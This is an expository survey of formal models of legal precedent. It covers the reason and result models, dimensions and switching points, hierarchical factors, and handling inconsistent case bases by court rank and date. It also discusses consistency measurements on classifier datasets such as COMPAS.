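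A mixture like this is a poor basis for long inferences. In *Pierson v Post*, a fox-hunting case, the New York court ranked the social usefulness of the hunt below the hunter's lack of possession. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, about a man who fired guns to scare ducks away from his neighbour's land, an English court ranked the lack of possession below the fact that the plaintiff was on his own land. Suppose a third court had ranked that fact below commercial competition. If priorities could be chained, a fourth court would have to rank social usefulness below competition, although no court had compared the two. Default logic permits a rule that chains priorities, but Horty thinks it may be too strong for the common law, since the ordering would then contain collective judgments that no court had made.

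### Binding and persuasive precedent

Many precedents are only persuasive: a court has to take them seriously but may depart from them even when the new case has no distinguishing factor. Some carry more weight than others. Since 1966 the UK's highest court has been free to depart from its own past decisions when that seems right, but it has said that this takes much more than doubts about the old decision's correctness.

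Soft constraints of this kind come from changing d5, the default that put *Young* above the court's own values. The court's view of the merits is the same in every row of the table.

| How the court treats *Young* | Ranking of d3 (own values) and d4 (*Young*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It is binding | d4 above d3 | Defendant must win |
| It is persuasive, and the court has good reason to depart from it | d3 above d4 | Plaintiff must win |
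| It is persuasive, and the court has reasons both to defer and to depart | Conflicting defaults, neither stronger | Court may decide either way |

Persuasive precedent may be a better model than binding precedent for a person who decides alone. A father raising his children by himself has no agreement like Jack and Jo's to keep, but he may think it unfair to treat Emma and Max differently without a good reason. His past decisions then have some priority over his mood tonight, but a strong enough reason can override them.

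Mullins proposes to keep priorities for persuasive precedent and to model binding precedent by exclusion. *Young* would then exclude d2 whenever the plaintiff never had possession. The fisherman loses either way, as one would expect from Mullins's earlier result that the reason model is equivalent to one with protected reasons, but the recorded reasoning differs. With priorities, the extension contains the statement that livelihood ranks below possession, so the court has accepted *Young*'s ranking. With exclusion, the extension can contain the opposite ranking along with a decision for the defendant. The court then believes that the fisherman has the better case but finds against him because it is bound. English judges do write like this, and one called a ruling that precedent forced on him "bordering on the absurd". Anyone who wants to know which precedents judges regard as mistakes would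 learn more from the record under exclusion.

Exclusion also separates binding from persuasive authority. If a persuasive case favours the fisherman but *Young* binds, the fisherman loses however highly the court ranks the persuasive case, because the default it would strengthen is excluded. Priorities can't be chained through *Young* either, since excluding d2 implies no general ranking of livelihood. If a court finds that *Young* was decided per incuriam, a further default cancels *Young*'s exclusion, and the fisherman's livelihood counts again without the court having to outweigh the precedent.

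Neither version measures how persuasive a precedent is. An ordering can rank the court's reason for departing above the precedent, but it cannot require that the reason be much stronger. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry suggested giving precedents numerical weights. Mullins finds this implausible and mentions other possibilities, such as allowing only certain values to justify a departure, or deriving a precedent's strength from the cases where courts have followed it or departed from it.

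### Justifications instead of defaults

A rival account replaces default logic, partly because default logic does not require a fact to be relevant to what follows from it. An extension contains everything that its conclusions imply, so if Jo ought to post a letter, then on either of Horty's definitions she also ought to post it or burn it. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 how odd this sounds, and the problem is common in logics of obligation.

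The rival account starts from justification logic, which Sergei Artemov developed for reasoning about proofs. In that logic, t : φ means that t justifies φ, and the account of precedent treats t as a reason for φ. The logic can distinguish two logically equivalent reasons, so one may support a conclusion that the other doesn't. Because reasons are objects in the language, the logic can also include an operation that combines them, which default logic lacks. The account leaves the properties of this operation open because legal systems may combine reasons in different ways.

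That openness makes it harder to settle new cases with old ones. If we drop the assumption that an extra factor never weakens its side, *Young* binds a later court only when the facts are the same, since any added or missing factor might change how the remaining ones combine. For a precedent to settle more cases than that, a legal system needs rules for how its reasons combine, and choosing them involves the same choice that Prakken and Sartor made in 1998.

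## What if facts come in degrees, are unknown or combine into broader concepts?

Young had almost closed his net when Hitchens rowed in, but the factor "never had possession" doesn't show how close he came. It would apply equally to a fisherman who had barely begun to lower his net. Many facts in trade secrets law also come in degrees. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, courts should consider how widely the information is known outside the business, how much its owner spent on developing it, and how easily others could duplicate it.

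Lists of factors also can't show that nobody has checked whether a fact is true, or that several facts together establish something broader, such as that the information was secret. Researchers have extended the models to cover these situations, and the extensions change which outcomes past cases force.

### Facts that come in degrees

One option is to split a dimension into several factors. CATO has a factor for secrets disclosed to outsiders and a stronger one for secrets disclosed in a public forum. Bench-Capon points out that a factor favoring the plaintiff, such as security measures, might outweigh disclosure to some outsiders but not disclosure in a public forum.

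Other researchers keep the whole dimension in the model, as an ordered set of possible values. A value that is better for one side is worse for the other. In the usual example, which Prakken and Sartor introduced in 1998, a court must decide whether a taxpayer who has lived abroad for a time has changed her fiscal domicile, the country where she is resident for tax. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both favour change.

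The result model extends easily to dimensions. A precedent forces its outcome if the new case is at least as favourable to that outcome on every dimension. Suppose a court found that a taxpayer's domicile had changed when she had spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 percent of her income there. A later taxpayer with 36 months and 70 percent must get the same decision. If she instead spent 24 months abroad and earned 75 percent of her income there, the precedent does not bind the court, because her stay was shorter.

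Now suppose the first court said that a stay of at least 12 months was enough. In the version of the reason model that Horty published in 2019, the later court is still free in the case with 24 months and 75 percent. One would expect it to be bound, since the stay was twice as long as it needed to be and the share of income was higher.

In that version, a court gives reasons by comparing a value with a reference value it chooses. "The stay was at least 12 months" is a reason for change, and "the stay was at most 24 months" is a reason against it. Both are true of the later taxpayer, so the later court can rule against change by citing the second. The earlier court never weighed that reason, because the earlier taxpayer stayed for 30 months, so the two decisions don't conflict.

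A court can distinguish the precedent whenever the new case is weaker on any dimension, however slightly. A precedent forces the same outcome only if every reason against that outcome in the new case was also present in the old one. If reasons include "at most 24 months", "at most 25 months" and so on, the precedent is binding only if the new case is at least as strong on every dimension, which is the result model's test. The earlier court's stated reason then makes no difference, because any case that strong will satisfy it.

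In *Modifying the reason model*, Horty (2020) calls this collapse into the result model surprising and changes the reason model to keep the two apart. Prakken reports that the revised model no longer has the odd consequence about the 24-month stay. To avoid that consequence, a model has to stop a later court from treating 24 months as a new reason against change when an earlier court has said that 12 months would be enough.

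Rigoni's 2018 solution gives each dimension a switching point, which separates the values that favour one side from those that favour the other. The switching point can be a range of neutral values. For example, stays of 12 months or more might favour change, stays of six months or less might count against it, and stays in between might be neutral. A court then can't cite a 24-month stay as a reason against change, because a stay that long favours change.

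Prakken objects that nobody may be able to say in general where the switching points are. Whether earning 60 percent of one's income abroad favours change or counts against it may depend on the rest of the case, and Rissland and Ashley argued that the judge should decide this, not the person who builds the program. Horty's reference values are easier to supply because courts choose them case by case, but an analyst still has to find them in the opinions. It is uncontroversial, though, that a higher percentage of foreign income favours change more than a lower one.

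Prakken's own model needs only this ordering. A precedent forces its outcome if the new case is at least as favourable as the stated reason on every dimension that the reason mentions. In the table, the precedent is again a stay of 30 months with 60 percent of income earned abroad, and the stated reason for change is a stay of at least 12 months. All the taxpayers, including the first, kept their houses at home, which counts against change. Rigoni's model uses the switching points given above for the stay. For income earned abroad, a share of 60 percent or more favours change and a share of 30 percent or less counts against it.

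| Stay abroad | Income earned abroad | Result model and Horty's 2019 reason model | Rigoni's model | Prakken's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 70% | Must find change | Must find change | Must find change |
| 24 months | 75% | Free | Must find change | Must find change |
| 24 months | 50% | Free | Must find change | Must find change |
| 24 months | 20% | Free | Free | Must find change |
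| 9 months | 80% | Free | Free | Free |

The fourth taxpayer's case shows the weakness of Prakken's model. The earlier court didn't mention income in its reason, so the later court can't treat her low foreign income as an exception. Prakken recognises that this may be too rigid and considers two ways to loosen the model. The first would let a court depart from the precedent whenever an unmentioned dimension was less favourable than before, but then every reason would in effect cover every dimension, and a court could no longer rule that income was irrelevant. The second would let a court depart because of any value on an unmentioned dimension, even because the taxpayer had earned *more* than 60 percent abroad, which is absurd. He also suggests letting analysts mark which side a value favours only where this is clear, but he doesn't develop the idea.

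Courts must also choose thresholds that are consistent with earlier decisions. Suppose one court found no change for a taxpayer who spent eight months abroad and earned 60 percent of her income there, and gave exactly those values as its reason. If another court rules for change in a case with 15 months and 60 percent, it may not say that eight months and 60 percent were enough, because a later case with exactly those values would then have to come out both ways.

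Bench-Capon and Atkinson think this complication is unnecessary, because dimensions matter only in deciding which factors a case has, and precedent can then deal with factors alone. A tax court would first decide whether 24 months counts as a long stay, and then weigh "long stay" against the factors on the other side. This leaves the reason model unchanged, but someone still has to draw the line between long and short stays. If earlier courts have drawn it, a later court must ask how far their decisions bind it at this stage too.

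### Facts nobody has checked

When the description of a case leaves out a factor, either the factor doesn't apply or nobody knows whether it does. If a trade secrets case doesn't have the factor "disclosed to outsiders", either the plaintiff told no outsiders or the record doesn't show whether she did. When a factor is known not to apply, that may or may not count for the other side, though a lack of security measures does in CATO.

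In Jack and Jo's household, the reason model required Jack to let Sam stay up only on the assumption that absent facts are neutral. If we instead count neglected chores as a reason against staying up, Jack may refuse Sam, because that reason did not apply to Emma, who had done her chores.

Prakken proves that such choices never affect the result model but can affect the reason model. If the absence of every factor counts for the other side, the reason model again forces the same outcomes as the result model, because any factor that the earlier winner had and the new party lacks becomes a new reason against the new party, whether or not the earlier court relied on it. Horty suggests deciding factor by factor whether absence should count. Rissland and Ashley would count it only where a judge has said it counts.

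van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, let each factor be true, false or unknown. Suppose Jack hasn't looked at Max's homework. He knows that Max is over nine, has done his chores and left his dinner. If Jack treats the unfinished homework as false because he has no evidence of it, Emma's case forces him to let Max stay up. If he then opens Max's exercise book and finds a blank page, he is free to refuse. For this reason, van Woerkom and colleagues describe the outcomes that precedents force on incomplete facts as tentative.

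Jack can also make the opposite error. On the result model, Emma's case binds him only if Max has every factor in his favour that Emma had, including the chores. If Jack doesn't know whether Max did them and treats "chores done" as false, he will think he is free when he may not be.

In models without intermediate steps, one check shows whether missing information could change an outcome. To test whether he must say yes, Jack assumes that every unchecked fact against Max is true and every unchecked fact in Max's favour is false. If Emma's case still forces a yes, it will do so whatever Jack finds, because removing a factor against Max or adding one for him can't change that. If it doesn't, Jack has to look at the homework.

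### Precedents that bind step by step

A court in a trade secrets case usually settles intermediate questions before deciding who wins. It first decides whether the owner made enough effort to keep the information secret, then whether the information was a trade secret. CATO's hierarchy of factors contains such steps, and two recent models let precedents bind at each one.

In the model of van Woerkom and colleagues, each concept in the hierarchy has other concepts or basic facts below it that support or oppose it. Precedent can settle any concept except the basic facts. A case base forces a concept in a new case if the decision maker has already found that it holds there, or if it held in some precedent and

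- everything supporting it that held in the precedent also holds in the new case, or the case base forces it there;
- everything opposing it that holds in the new case, or that the case base forces there, also held in the precedent.

The definition refers to itself, but this causes no trouble because each step moves down the hierarchy until it reaches the basic facts.

Suppose a new plaintiff had a confidential relationship with the defendant and tried to keep her information secret, but no court has decided whether it is a trade secret. In one precedent, the plaintiff won because there was a confidential relationship and the information was a trade secret, although the defendant could have obtained it legitimately. This precedent alone doesn't force a win for the new plaintiff. In a second precedent, the court held that information was a trade secret because its owner had tried to keep it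 secret, although it was available elsewhere. Together they force a win, because the second establishes that the new plaintiff has a trade secret and the first then applies. This holds even if the plaintiff in the second case lost for some other reason.

When precedents bind in steps, as in the layered model, a new precedent can undo an outcome that the old cases force. In the models without steps, a new precedent can force further outcomes but can't undo those already forced. Suppose a plaintiff has a trade secret, but others already know the information. In the only precedent, a plaintiff with a trade secret won against a defendant who could not have obtained the information legitimately. Nothing yet shows that the new defendant could have obtained it legitimately, so the precedent forces a win for the plaintiff. Then a court in an unrelated dispute holds that information others already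 know can be obtained legitimately. That ruling gives the new defendant an advantage that the earlier one lacked, so the first precedent no longer forces an outcome, even though the facts are the same and no court has overruled anything.

This model extends the result model and so ignores stated reasons. Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* extends the reason model and compares its layered form with a "flat" one that links each basic fact directly to the outcome. In its example, Jack and Jo now must decide about ice cream. They agree that good behaviour at home is a reason for ice cream and bad behaviour at school is a reason against it. Folding one's clothes and making one's bed count towards a tidy room, and so towards good behaviour at home, while leaving toys on the floor counts against it. Handing in homework counts towards good behaviour at school, while inattention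 and interrupting the teacher count against it.

One day Emma folds her clothes but leaves her toys on the floor. At school she hands in her homework but is inattentive. Jo decides that the folded clothes make Emma's room tidy, so Emma behaved well at home, but that her inattention means she behaved badly at school. Jo gives her ice cream because she thinks good behaviour at home matters more than bad behaviour at school. Then Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream.

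In the layered model, Jack has to agree, because Max behaved well at home and badly at school, and Jo has already decided that the first outweighs the second. The flat model records only that folding clothes outweighs leaving toys on the floor and being inattentive, not that both children behaved well at home and badly at school. Max didn't fold any clothes, so Jack is free to refuse.

The models can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that Emma folded her clothes, left no toys out, handed in her homework and was inattentive. Jo decides that she behaved well both at home and at school, and gives her ice cream for behaving well at home. Max also folded his clothes and was inattentive, but he didn't hand in his homework.

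| Emma, who got ice cream | Max | Layered model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded clothes; left toys out; handed in homework; inattentive | Made his bed; interrupted his teacher | Jack must say yes | Jack is free |
| Folded clothes; handed in homework; inattentive | Folded clothes; inattentive | Jack is free | Jack must say yes |

In the second pair, folded clothes outrank inattention without qualification in the flat model, so Max must have ice cream. In the layered model, Max behaved badly at school and Emma didn't. Jo has never weighed bad behaviour at school against anything, so her earlier decisions don't require her to give Max ice cream. The layered model's result is more plausible, because only Emma's homework kept her inattention from counting against her.

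### Do intermediate concepts bind anyone?

Bench-Capon doesn't think intermediate concepts should affect what precedents require, at least in law. He accepts that courts are bound by past rulings on issues, because statutes, leading cases and authoritative commentaries set out the issues a judge has to resolve. But he thinks the researchers who built the hierarchies invented the concepts between the issues and the basic facts to describe how judges had reasoned, and he sees no suggestion that judges use these concepts or would acknowledge them. CATO needed them only to group factors that could replace or cancel one another, and later programs such as IBP did without them. When a court is bound under the layered model but not under the flat one, Bench-Capon concludes that it isn't really bound.

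Canavotto and Horty don't dispute his account of trade secrets law, saying they lack the expertise. They reply that rankings of basic factors also have little force unless decision makers broadly agree on what the factors are. They think people often do agree about intermediate concepts. For example, most parents would accept that making one's bed is part of tidying one's room. The concept of a tidy room also explains why folding clothes and making the bed are interchangeable, so it is more than a label for interchangeable facts.

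Bench-Capon also blames the second ice cream result on the way Canavotto and Horty flatten cases. He would include Emma's homework in Jo's flat reason because it neutralised her inattention, and Jack would then be free to refuse Max. Canavotto and Horty answer that parents expect homework and don't give ice cream for it. They borrow a term from Dancy and call the homework an enabler, a condition that lets the folded clothes count in favour of ice cream without being a reason for it. The standard reason model doesn't include enablers. Canavotto and Horty suggest adding them, but point out that Jo's step-by-step reasoning is what makes the homework an enabler.

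The disagreement is mostly about whether decision makers reason through the intermediate steps. If Jo said that Emma could have ice cream because she had behaved well at home, Jack has good grounds to treat that as Jo's ruling. But if Jo said only that Emma had folded her clothes, and an analyst added that this counted as behaving well, Jack has no reason to feel bound by the analyst's addition. A group can avoid most of Bench-Capon's objection by writing its intermediate findings into its decisions.

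### Too many situations, too few cases

The strongest practical argument for breaking decisions into parts is that whole cases rarely match. CATO's 26 factors allow 2^26, or about 67 million, fact situations, and *Mason* settles 4,096 of them on the result model. If each of CATO's 148 cases settled that many with no overlap, together they would settle about 606,000, less than one percent of the total. If each court had relied on only one of three factors in the winner's favour, the share would rise to about 3.6 percent on the reason model. A court with new facts will therefore nearly always be free to decide either way, and a lawyer who wants to avoid a precedent can usually find a distinguishing factor.

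Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, argue that precedents should bind issue by issue. The method can settle the new dispute in Prakken's example, in which the defendant bribed an employee and the plaintiff took security measures, but she told outsiders her secret and her product could be reverse-engineered. On whole cases, neither of Prakken's two precedents forced an outcome. Bench-Capon reaches a decision by taking the questions separately:

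- Was the information valuable? The ease of reverse engineering counts against this and the security measures count for it. On his reading, the court in *Mason* ranked security measures higher, so the plaintiff wins this issue.
- Did the plaintiff keep the information secret? Disclosure to outsiders counts against this and the security measures count for it. The first of Prakken's precedents had the same conflict, and the plaintiff couldn't have won that case without winning this issue.
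- Did the defendant do wrong? He bribed an employee, and nothing counts on the other side.

The plaintiff therefore wins. *Mason* couldn't have helped her as a whole case, partly because Mason complained of a breach of confidence rather than bribery, but this difference is irrelevant to the question of value.

Bench-Capon has drawn up a tree of such questions for trade secrets law. No question in it depends on more than five factors or narrower questions, so none has more than 2^5 = 32 possible situations. Many have far fewer. Whether the plaintiff took adequate care with outsiders depends only on whether she told them her secret and whether she restricted what they could do with it. Only three of the four combinations can occur, because she can't restrict disclosures she never made. Bench-Capon estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree, even on the result model,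 and IBP had more than 180 cases.

That number holds only if the 150 cases cover the right combinations. Real disputes tend to repeat the common combinations, so a court might wait a long time for a precedent on a rare one.

The structure of the tree also affects who wins. Bench-Capon lists security measures under both value and secrecy, which he thinks fits the opinion in *Mason*. If they came only under secrecy, the plaintiff in Prakken's new dispute would have had no answer to reverse engineering and would have lost on value. The tree also requires a plaintiff to establish both, so one who proves secrecy beyond doubt still loses if she narrowly fails on value. Bench-Capon mentions that a court could instead weigh together all the factors bearing on whether the information was a trade secret. But there are 11 of these, which makes 2,048 combinations, so precedents would become scarce again.

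He calls his own estimate "rather sanguine". The law changes, and any collection of cases is likely to contain some biased or mistaken decisions. The method also takes the factors as given, although many of the facts behind them come in degrees. Two analysts who disagree about whether a plaintiff's security measures were good enough will record different factors, and may then find that different precedents apply.

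## What happens when past decisions conflict?

In a large case base, some mistaken decisions are likely to contradict other decisions. The definitions given so far assume a consistent case base and don't work without one. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* uses three small trade secrets cases to illustrate the problem.

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
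|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure case | plaintiff | security measures | reverse-engineerable; disclosed to outsiders |
| Deception case | defendant | security measures; deception | reverse-engineerable |
| New dispute | to be decided | security measures; deception | reverse-engineerable; disclosed to outsiders |

The new plaintiff took security measures, as the winner of the disclosure case did, and no factor counts against her that didn't count against that earlier plaintiff. On the result model, she must win. But the new defendant can point to reverse engineering, as the winner of the deception case did, and no factor counts against him that didn't count against that earlier defendant, so he must win too.

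The reason model's definition of an allowed decision fails in the opposite way. It requires the case base to be consistent after the decision, but these two precedents already conflict. The court is therefore not allowed to rule for either side in any dispute, even one about bribery that has nothing to do with either precedent.

### Adding no new conflict

In 2022, Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, worked out a repair that Horty had sketched in 2011. Courts don't have to keep the case base consistent. They only have to avoid making it worse. Let inc(Γ) be the set of conflicts in a case base Γ, meaning the pairs of reasons that Γ ranks in both directions. A court may decide Y for s on the basis of R exactly when

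inc(Γ ∪ {(Y, R, s)}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

A decision may repeat an old conflict as long as it doesn't add a new one. If the case base is consistent, this rule gives the same answers as the original definition.

In the new trade secrets dispute, the court may rule for either side, but only for certain reasons. It may rule for the plaintiff because of her security measures, since that only repeats rankings from the disclosure case. It cannot rule for her because of the deception alone. The deception case ranked deception below reverse engineering and no case has ranked them the other way, so the ruling would create a new conflict. To avoid a new conflict, a ruling for the defendant must cite reverse engineering, with or without the disclosure.

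Canavotto also gives a short test for whether a proposed decision is allowed. The precedents forbid it exactly when it has at least one *defeater* and no *supporter*. A defeater is a precedent for the other side that conflicts with the proposed decision, because the facts of each case include the reason stated in the other. A supporter is a precedent for the same side whose stated reason is part of the proposed reason and whose facts include every opposing factor in the new dispute.

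A supporter already contains every ranking that the proposed decision would make, so the decision adds nothing new. If there is no supporter, no precedent ranks all the losing side's factors together below the proposed reason. If there is also a defeater, which ranks those factors above that reason, the decision would create a new conflict. With CATO's 148 cases, the test takes fewer than 300 comparisons.

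Canavotto proves that every dispute has at least one allowed decision. Suppose a court wants to rule for the plaintiff, citing all her factors, but finds a defeater, which is an earlier case that a defendant won for a reason also present in the new dispute, even though all of the new plaintiff's factors were present then too. That earlier case supports a ruling for the new defendant that cites all his factors, so the court may make that ruling.

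So the precedents never require both outcomes. The forcing test from the consistent case is still useful. If the precedents force only one outcome, the court must reach it. If they force neither, the court may choose either outcome. If they force both, the court may still choose either, but it must rely on a reason that a precedent supporting that outcome has already endorsed.

Conflicting precedents can still settle new cases. In one of Canavotto's examples, Mr A and Mrs B both ask to change their fiscal domicile after one month abroad, and both have permanent jobs there. Mr A loses because of his short stay. Mrs B, who has also opened a foreign bank account, wins because of her job, so the two decisions conflict over whether a job outweighs a short stay. Mr C then applies with the same short stay and a permanent job, but he has kept a house at home. He must lose because Mr A's case established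 that a job doesn't make up for so short a stay. Mrs B's case doesn't help him, since she had no house at home.

When every option contradicts some precedent and the court may still go either way, Canavotto suggests counting each decision's supporters and defeaters. One decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. The trade secrets dispute is a tie, because each available decision has one of each. Counting also has the weakness that if several courts have copied an early mistake, each copy counts as another supporter. Canavotto leaves open whether a decision that contradicts no precedent is always better than one that contradicts some.

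A more serious problem is that a forbidden decision gains force once a court has made it. Suppose the disclosure case came first. It required the plaintiff to win the deception case, so the later court broke the rule. Under Canavotto's definition, that decision is forbidden beforehand but afterwards counts like any other precedent, so later courts are free to decide either way in disputes that the disclosure case alone would have settled. By the same reasoning, Jack could free himself from one of Jo's precedents by ignoring it once.

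### Rank and date

Courts give some conflicting decisions more weight than others. Broughton's model combines a stronger constraint for a higher court's precedents with a weaker one for a court's own. One of the constraints he considers, the strict model, doesn't let a court distinguish a new case from a precedent. But according to *A Modal Logic* (October 2025), if even one case in the collection mistakenly violates a higher court's precedent, Broughton's model can no longer force an outcome in any new case.

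*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* discards such a case instead. It gives each case a court and a date, and it records which courts rank above which and whose decisions bind whom. The procedure for a new dispute then has four steps:

1. Collect the earlier cases that bear on the dispute and come from courts whose decisions bind this one.
2. Remove those that a court with the necessary power has overruled.
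3. Remove this court's own decisions *per incuriam*, meaning those in which it went against a binding precedent without the power to do so.
4. If the remaining cases conflict, follow the highest court, and follow its most recent decision if its own cases conflict.

The status of overruled and careless cases can be derived in the logic from ranks, dates and outcomes, so nobody has to label them in advance. A careless decision cannot overrule a precedent, so the old precedent remains in force. A court that contradicts a precedent isn't careless if another court had already overruled that precedent. Checking one case can therefore require checking several others, but this process always ends.

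In the paper's main example, the High Court of England and Wales has to decide a dispute on which six earlier cases bear.

| Case, oldest first | Winner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plaintiff | Supreme Court decision, overruled by case 3 |
| 2 | plaintiff | binding, from a court below the Supreme Court |
| 3 | defendant | binding, from the Supreme Court |
| 4 | plaintiff | *per incuriam*, because it contradicted case 3 |
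| 5 | defendant | County Court decision, which binds nobody |
| 6 | plaintiff | County Court decision, which binds nobody |

Plaintiffs won four of the six cases, but the High Court must find for the defendant because only cases 2 and 3 still bind it, and case 3 comes from a higher court than case 2.

These rules can require different courts to decide the same dispute differently. Suppose that the Court of Appeal, which must follow its own decisions, decided the disclosure case and later the deception case. If the Court of Appeal hears the new dispute, it discards the deception case as careless and must find for the plaintiff. If the High Court hears it, the court has to respect both decisions, because a lower court may not disregard a higher court's careless decision. It follows the later one and must find for the defendant, so the plaintiff has to pay for an appeal to win. The logic adopts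 the restriction on lower courts from English law, where it stops them from deciding for themselves which of the higher courts' decisions were mistakes.

The logic also treats overruling as all or nothing. Suppose the Supreme Court, which may depart from its own decisions, had decided both trade secrets precedents. The deception case would then have overruled the disclosure case, which would lose all its force. But the disclosure case also ranked security measures above disclosure to outsiders, and the deception case did not address that ranking. A model that stored rankings could keep it.

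The logic doesn't define when one case bears on another, so a user has to supply a test such as the result model's. It also treats bindingness as all or nothing, whereas the UK Supreme Court treats its own decisions as binding when only some of its justices sit. If two equally ranked cases were decided on the same day, or in the same week if the user prefers, the logic may leave both outcomes standing because neither court could have read the other's judgment. The paper provides the theory for software that could check decisions against precedent, but not the software itself or a test on real cases. Rank can't settle a conflict between two parents of equal authority, but dates can. Jack and Jo have agreed to follow each other's decisions, so if Jack ignored one of Jo's precedents, the logic would discard his decision and keep hers.

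### How often do records conflict?

van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, measured conflict in the kind of data people use to train classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. They treated each row of data as a precedent, with the recorded features as its facts and the label as its outcome. Rows have no stated reasons, so they used the result model, extended to dimensions.

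The model requires a specification of which outcome each feature favours. To determine this, van Woerkom and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. They used only the direction of each effect. If people with more prior offences reoffend more often, every additional offence counts towards reoffending. Earlier work by Prakken and Ratsma used the simple correlation between each feature and the outcome, which handles rare categories badly because their correlation with anything is close to zero.

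They then computed a consistency percentage, the share of cases that no other case forces towards the opposite outcome. They also counted landmarks, cases whose recorded outcome no other case forces. For any case that isn't a landmark, the other cases would have forced its recorded outcome if it had been new, so the landmark counts show how many outcomes the precedents settle. The third column of the table comes from these counts.

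| Data | Cases | Other cases force the recorded outcome | No other case forces the opposite outcome (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Graduate admissions | 500 | 82% | 91.2% |
| Customers leaving a telephone company | 7,010 | 14.3% | 95.6% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 99.5% | 48.5% |
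| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 98.5% | 8.1% |
| COMPAS data, relabelled by a simple rule | 907 | 99.3% | 100% |

In the mushroom data, the other cases force the right outcome for all but 23 mushrooms and never force a wrong one. These figures don't measure accuracy on new cases, because van Woerkom and colleagues held no cases back for testing and set the direction of each feature from the same data. The mushrooms are hypothetical samples, several of the other data sets are at least partly invented, and none of the data sets records judges' rulings.

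A high consistency percentage can be misleading, as the telephone company's data show. When van Woerkom and colleagues set the directions by simple correlation, the data were only 59.2 percent consistent, and other cases forced the recorded outcome for 82 percent of customers. Logistic regression raised consistency to 95.6 percent, which they take as a sign that it is the better method. But it also cut the share of customers with a forced outcome to 14 percent. Most of the conflicts disappeared because most customers no longer had a precedent that applied to them.

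### One woman and five thousand precedents

The lowest consistency comes from the only data about real people in the criminal justice system. The data cover people assessed by COMPAS, a program that US courts use to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published them in 2016, including whether each person committed another offence within two years. Van Woerkom and colleagues used six features: age, sex, the seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and prior offences.

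Much of the inconsistency comes from two people. One is a woman of 49 with a minor charge, no prior offences and no time in jail or custody, who reoffended. On every feature except age, she is at the end of the scale least associated with reoffending. The model therefore treats everyone aged 49 or younger as at least as likely to reoffend as she was, so her case forces the outcome "reoffends" for all of them, including 2,296 people who didn't. The other is a man of 23 with 11 prior offences and 70 days in jail, who did not reoffend. His case forces the outcome "doesn't reoffend" for 4,036 people, 1,765 of whom did reoffend.

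For at least 90 percent of the people in the data, other cases force both outcomes. If these were court decisions, a court applying Canavotto's definition would be free to decide nearly all similar cases either way.

But the label for the woman of 49 records what she did, not what someone decided, and there is no reason for one person's conduct to follow another's. To test this explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and prior offences and replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a rule that predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The relabelled data were completely consistent, and six landmarks forced all the other outcomes.

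In a companion paper, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the program's own outputs follow precedent. Its risk scores appeared highly inconsistent, which they argue is because the data lack important information that the program used. Its recommendations about how closely to supervise each person were highly consistent. The researchers also found errors in how the data convert raw scores into the published scale from one to ten, which casts doubt on earlier studies of the same data.

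A decision maker can also follow a rule perfectly and still look inconsistent because the model describes the facts badly. The welfare data concern an imaginary benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, and a fixed rule determines every label. Under the rule, the hospital has to be near if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. Distance therefore supports different outcomes for different patients, but the model assumes it always supports the same one. Similarly, the required age depends on the person's sex. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex, and simplified the rule to match, consistency rose from 48.5 to 100 percent. The tort data have the same problem on a smaller scale, because one feature can support either outcome depending on the others.

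So a low percentage is weak evidence that the people who made the decisions were careless or arbitrary. The labels may not be decisions, the record may omit facts that mattered, or a feature may not have a fixed side. The percentage also exaggerates the effect of a single odd case, since it counts everyone that case contradicts. It makes more sense to look at particular conflicting pairs and ask the people who decided them how the cases differed. If they name a fact that the record lacks, the list of factors needs another entry. If they can't, at least one of the decisions is probably a mistake.

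High consistency is even weaker evidence that the decisions were good. It shows either that the decision makers, or a rule they followed, counted each recorded fact toward the same side from case to case, or that few of their cases were comparable. A court that always ruled against the poorer party would be perfectly consistent if the record included the parties' wealth.

### Explaining a classifier by its precedents

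Many classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow. Prakken and Ratsma proposed explaining a classifier's outputs to the people they affect by comparing the new case with relevant training examples, which serve as precedents. Suppose that a classifier rates a 24-year-old with ten prior offences as high risk. The explanation can cite a 30-year-old with five prior offences who got the same rating, if the training data contain one, since the new person is younger and has more offences. Supporters argue that people are used to reasoning by analogy, and that training examples are real evidence because the classifier learned from them.

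In the COMPAS results, if the cited examples record whether people really reoffended, most people have an equally strong precedent for the opposite answer, so a citation doesn't justify the answer they got. van Woerkom and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to take the direction of each feature from the classifier, because the aim is to explain how the classifier treats the features. If the cited examples are also the classifier's own past outputs, a citation shows that the classifier treated a comparable person the same way. It doesn't show how the classifier arrived at either answer, since the method assumes little or no access to its workings.

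Liu and colleagues work in the other direction, applying ideas from research on classifiers to precedent. One is the prime implicant, a minimal set of facts, present or absent, that guarantees an outcome. In Prakken's trade secrets example, if the first court relied on deception alone, deception and a product that can't be reverse-engineered form a prime implicant for the plaintiff. A defendant can see from this exactly which fact he would need to show, whereas he would have to work that out himself from an explanation by analogy.

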